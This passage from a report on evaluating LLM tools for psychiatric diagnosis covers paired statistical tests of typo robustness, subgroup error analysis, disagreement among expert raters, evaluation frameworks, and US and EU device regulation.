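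The clinic can use McNemar's test to check whether the 42 changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. The other 358 patients carry no information about this. If typos did no net harm, about 21 patients would move each way. With $b$ for the number who go from right to wrong and $c$ for the number who go from wrong to right,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} \approx 7.7$$

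If typos had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 70% and 65.5% accuracy would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time, so typos almost certainly lower the model's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.4 to 7.6 percentage points. The difference is detectable because the clinic compared answers for the same patients before and after adding typos. If it had treated the answers as coming from two separate groups of 400 people, the difference would have been compatible with chance (P = .17).

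McNemar's test measures only whether the changes favor one direction, so the clinic should report the flip rate as well. If repeating the original texts changes the diagnosis for 20 patients, ten in each direction, then typos probably explain only about half of the 42 changes but most or all of the net loss of 18 right answers, because random changes tend to cancel out. The calculation also assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. Five altered versions of each of 80 texts would make 400 pairs but provide much less evidence.

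A perfect result also needs care. If the true flip rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no flips in 300 patients would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A clinic that sees none can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. For $n$ patients without a flip, the highest rate $p$ that is still plausible satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

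By the rule of three, if a test of n texts finds no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A test of 300 texts with no flips therefore can't rule out a 1% rate, which would mean 500 flipped diagnoses a year in a service that handles 50,000 texts. The uncertainty is larger for small groups. If a test includes only 20 patients from a minority and finds no flips among them, their true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

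### What error analysis adds

An overall score doesn't show whom the tool fails or how badly. Suppose the clinic splits its 400 patients by age.

| Patients | Number | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 25 | 100 | 15 | 3 | −12 points |
| Over 25 | 300 | 15 | 9 | −2 points |

Typos make the tool much worse for young adults, but it might be acceptable for older adults, so the average drop of 4.5 points doesn't describe either group well.

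The 30 new errors also differ in how much harm they could do. Perhaps in 14 of them the model abstained needlessly, which wastes a few minutes of the psychiatrist's time. In ten it confused major depression with persistent depressive disorder, which may barely affect treatment. In the other six it listed only depression for a patient with bipolar disorder, who could then be prescribed an antidepressant alone and possibly have a manic episode. A second tool with 40 new errors, all needless abstentions, would score lower but might be safer.

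A clinician should read the six serious cases as well as count them. Reading them might show that the typos fell on the only sentence about past high moods, in which case a yes-or-no question on the form would help more than another model. Testers should choose the disorders and patient groups in advance, because if they check enough subgroups, the model will appear to do badly on some by chance. If they find an unexpected weakness, they should collect new texts and test again.

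These test results apply only to one version of one model with one prompt. Companies often replace their models, and a newer version that is more accurate on average can still misdiagnose some patients whom the old one diagnosed correctly. The clinic can compare the two versions in the same four-cell table, with the old version in the rows and the new one in the columns, and run McNemar's test again.

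### A tool for generating altered texts

Writing thousands of altered texts by hand isn't practical. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free program from IBM Research that offers 68 kinds of change in 11 families, from typos and extra spaces to paraphrases and added urgency. The program applies one change at a time, so testers can trace a changed diagnosis to the alteration that caused it. Most changes follow fixed rules and a seed number, so another team using the same text and seed gets the same result. The paraphrases and some other rewrites come from an LLM and can vary.

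Tran also measured whether the changes kept the meaning. Llama 3.3 70B compared 313 pairs of texts and rated the meaning as unchanged for all the changes to formatting and punctuation conventions, and for 74% of the changes to words, which include typos, dropped words and synonyms. The rate for word changes is too low for a psychiatric test unless clinicians check the rewrites. The test also used everyday sentences, and the judge may have been lenient, since it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning.

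Tran's preview of a larger study confirms that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Replacing words in a set of science questions with others that people easily confuse left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

### Whether artificial noise is realistic

Typos generated by a program and slang written by an LLM may not resemble what distressed people write. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors lowered most models' scores by several points, but that paraphrases written by GPT-4o usually lowered them little. They suggest that an LLM may make the question easier by standardizing the language. If so, testing with LLM-written slang could make a diagnostic tool look more robust than it is.

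The clinic can make artificial noise more realistic by counting the typos, hedges and digressions in its own patients' texts and matching the noise to them. It still needs artificial changes alongside real messy texts because only a controlled change, like the matched pairs in the eating disorder experiments, shows the effect of the wording. Real texts are the better measure of how accurate the tool will be in practice. If the tool does much worse on naturally messy texts than on tidy ones with added noise, the added noise may be too mild.

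### When experts disagree on the right answer

A more basic difficulty is that the clinicians may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, ADHD and other problems. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

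The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, which is still only "fair" under that guideline.

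Much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists consistently applying different standards. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for how clearly they conveyed the limits of an AI, because they rarely reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this second psychiatrist scored 4, the stricter one scored 163 at 2. More training in the scale would probably not have removed this difference. Ratings also varied more for replies about suicidal thoughts than for those about ADHD, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. The paper's text describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, but the deviation in its table is slightly higher for replies about hallucinations.

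These numbers may not carry over to diagnosis. They come from only three psychiatrists, who judged the quality of replies rather than what illness a person had. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) adds that more than 100 psychiatrists in an informal conference poll were also almost evenly split. The ICC is also low when all the replies are of similar quality, because there is little real variation to detect. The paper first describes 5 as the best score on its harm scales but later treats high scores as more harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist found the replies dangerous or nearly harmless.

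Agreement was much higher in *VERA-MH* (2026), where clinicians rating the safety of simulated chatbot conversations reached 0.77, corrected for chance. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the validation study for that test, agreement was 0.76 when GPT-4o joined the clinicians as an extra rater. *VERA-MH* had cut the number of questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. The 0.77 and 0.269 figures are different statistics and aren't directly comparable, but agreement seems to depend heavily on how specific the questions are. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since they could all be following a flawed rubric.

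When clinicians disagree on a diagnosis, it seems better to keep each clinician's label, because a majority vote would turn a two-to-one split into a single "correct" answer and hide the disagreement. Testers can score accuracy on the texts where all the clinicians agree. For the disputed texts, they can report separately whether the model's list includes each diagnosis that a clinician gave. Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting agreement in every study, asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and sending disputed cases to a person. The flip rate, which measures how often typos change the model's diagnosis, avoids part of the problem because the clinicians don't have to agree on the diagnosis, only that the typos left the facts unchanged.

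### Clinicians' own inconsistency and the cost of delay

A clinic can compare the model's consistency with that of its own psychiatrists, who also change their diagnoses. It can give the original and altered texts to the same psychiatrists, with a long enough gap that they don't remember the originals, or give the two versions to different psychiatrists. If 10% of the psychiatrists' diagnoses change after typos, a model's 10.5% is not a reason to reject it. In the triage comparison with physicians, though, most of the models were less consistent than the physicians. A model used by 500 clinics can also repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas five psychiatrists in a clinic make different mistakes, and colleagues can catch some of them.

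Testing also takes time while people wait for care. Jafari and colleagues quote an estimate of 11 years between the first symptoms of a mental illness and the start of treatment. It is unclear how much of that delay comes from a lack of diagnosis, but a test of this size adds relatively little to it. If three clinicians spend ten minutes on each of 400 texts, the labeling takes 200 hours. A bad tool could quickly use up nearly as much time. In the earlier screening example, the model wrongly flagged 190 of 1,000 people, and seeing each of them for an hour would take a psychiatrist 190 hours.

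A shortage of psychiatrists is a stronger argument for a lower pass mark where people would otherwise get no assessment at all. A lower mark may be reasonable there if the tool only suggests that someone see a nurse, but it would be much harder to justify if the tool's answer led straight to medication.

### From a test to a trial

Even a tool that passed every part of this test might not help patients. Psychiatrists might ignore its list or trust it too much, or diagnoses might improve without any change in treatment. Only a prospective trial can show a benefit. Such a trial could randomly assign clinics to work with or without the tool, then compare wrong prescriptions and patients' symptoms six months later. Leung's review found that prospective studies of any kind are rare. Testing on existing texts is a cheap way to reject a bad tool before it reaches patients in a trial.

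Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, offer a framework that connects the two. For a tool that assesses patients, they propose examining four things:

- validity, or whether it measures the right condition and not a neighboring one
- reliability, or whether its results hold over time and across populations
- implementation, or whether it fits into clinicians' work and improves their diagnoses
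- maintenance, or whether it keeps working as patients, language and the tool itself change

A diagnostic tool needs more evidence as its role grows. An exploratory tool needs technical tests, usually on existing data. The next stage involves experts and users, often in prospective studies, and a deployed tool needs evidence on safety, fairness and long-term effects. The protocol above covers validity and reliability but very little of what the two later stages require.

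The team also reviewed 135 papers on mental health from the main archive of language-technology research. Half of the papers relied only on technical measures such as accuracy and F1, and slightly more than half had no human evaluation (the review gives both 52% and 54%). In a random sample of 60 papers, the team placed 68% at the exploratory stage, 32% at the middle stage and none at the final stage.

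One of Arnaout and colleagues' case studies shows why a test should include neighboring disorders. Gu and colleagues (2025) had models estimate depression and worry from people's written answers, and the estimates agreed well with standard questionnaires. But when the models used the same answers to estimate both, the combined estimates correlated at 0.88 to 0.95, so the models barely separated the two, which a test on depression alone would have missed. The framework's main weakness, as Arnaout and colleagues acknowledge, is its lack of pass marks and detailed measures, so each clinic still has to decide how many errors are too many.

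### What the US regulator asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease, unless an exemption applies. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for its outside advisers, defines mental health diagnostics broadly, as devices intended to help assess, monitor or diagnose a patient. By November 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health uses.

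The list has since grown to 1,614 entries after the September 2026 update, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A 2025 copy of the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* mentions marking LLM-based devices only as a future step, so the list was a poor way to find them at the time.

For a device that needs its review, the FDA expects clinical evidence from well-controlled prospective trials that support the specific use, along with plans for safety monitoring and statistical analysis. In 2024 its advisers recommended that makers of devices built on generative AI also report how repeatable the answers are, how frequent and severe the errors are, and how the device performs under stress tests. These recommendations are close to the protocol above, but they are advice, and the briefing paper is not official guidance.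 A maker can also submit a plan for future changes to the device, which matters for models that change often.

The advisers met again in November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical therapy chatbot for depression, including a version that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they agreed that it was important for independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. They also discussed whether trials should show that the autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted the statistics to account for false negatives, the ill people a device misses. They did not focus on widely available chatbots (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025), although many people describe their symptoms to these products.

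Software that advises clinicians is exempt from device rules if it meets four legal conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains them. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms and notes, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The clinic's tool might qualify, since it gives a psychiatrist a list based on text. The same model would be a device if it gave its diagnosis directly to patients.

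A single diagnosis normally fails the third condition because the FDA treats it as a directive rather than support. Since January 2026, however, the agency has not intended to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this change as a softer stance. For diagnosis, this means the alternatives must be highly improbable. A tool that names only depression when bipolar disorder is still possible would not meet that standard, so a test that removes deciding facts matters legally as well as clinically.

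The fourth condition may be the hardest for an LLM to meet. The FDA recommends telling the clinician how developers built and validated the software, and showing which of the patient's data are missing. In one of its examples, software that ranks depression treatments counts as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify those that best match the patient. An LLM that diagnoses from patterns in its training text has no such studies to provide, and the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer. It is unclear whether those reasons would satisfy the FDA.

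The FDA also provides less written direction on clinical testing than before. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (JD Supra, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). Its decision-support guidance, reissued on January 29, still lists the withdrawn document among the agency's existing policies.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software that advises clinicians. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, medical software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death, which might apply to a tool that could miss a suicidal patient. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or above before sale. AI devices that need this assessment also count as high-risk under the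 EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so developers need to check the current text and dates.
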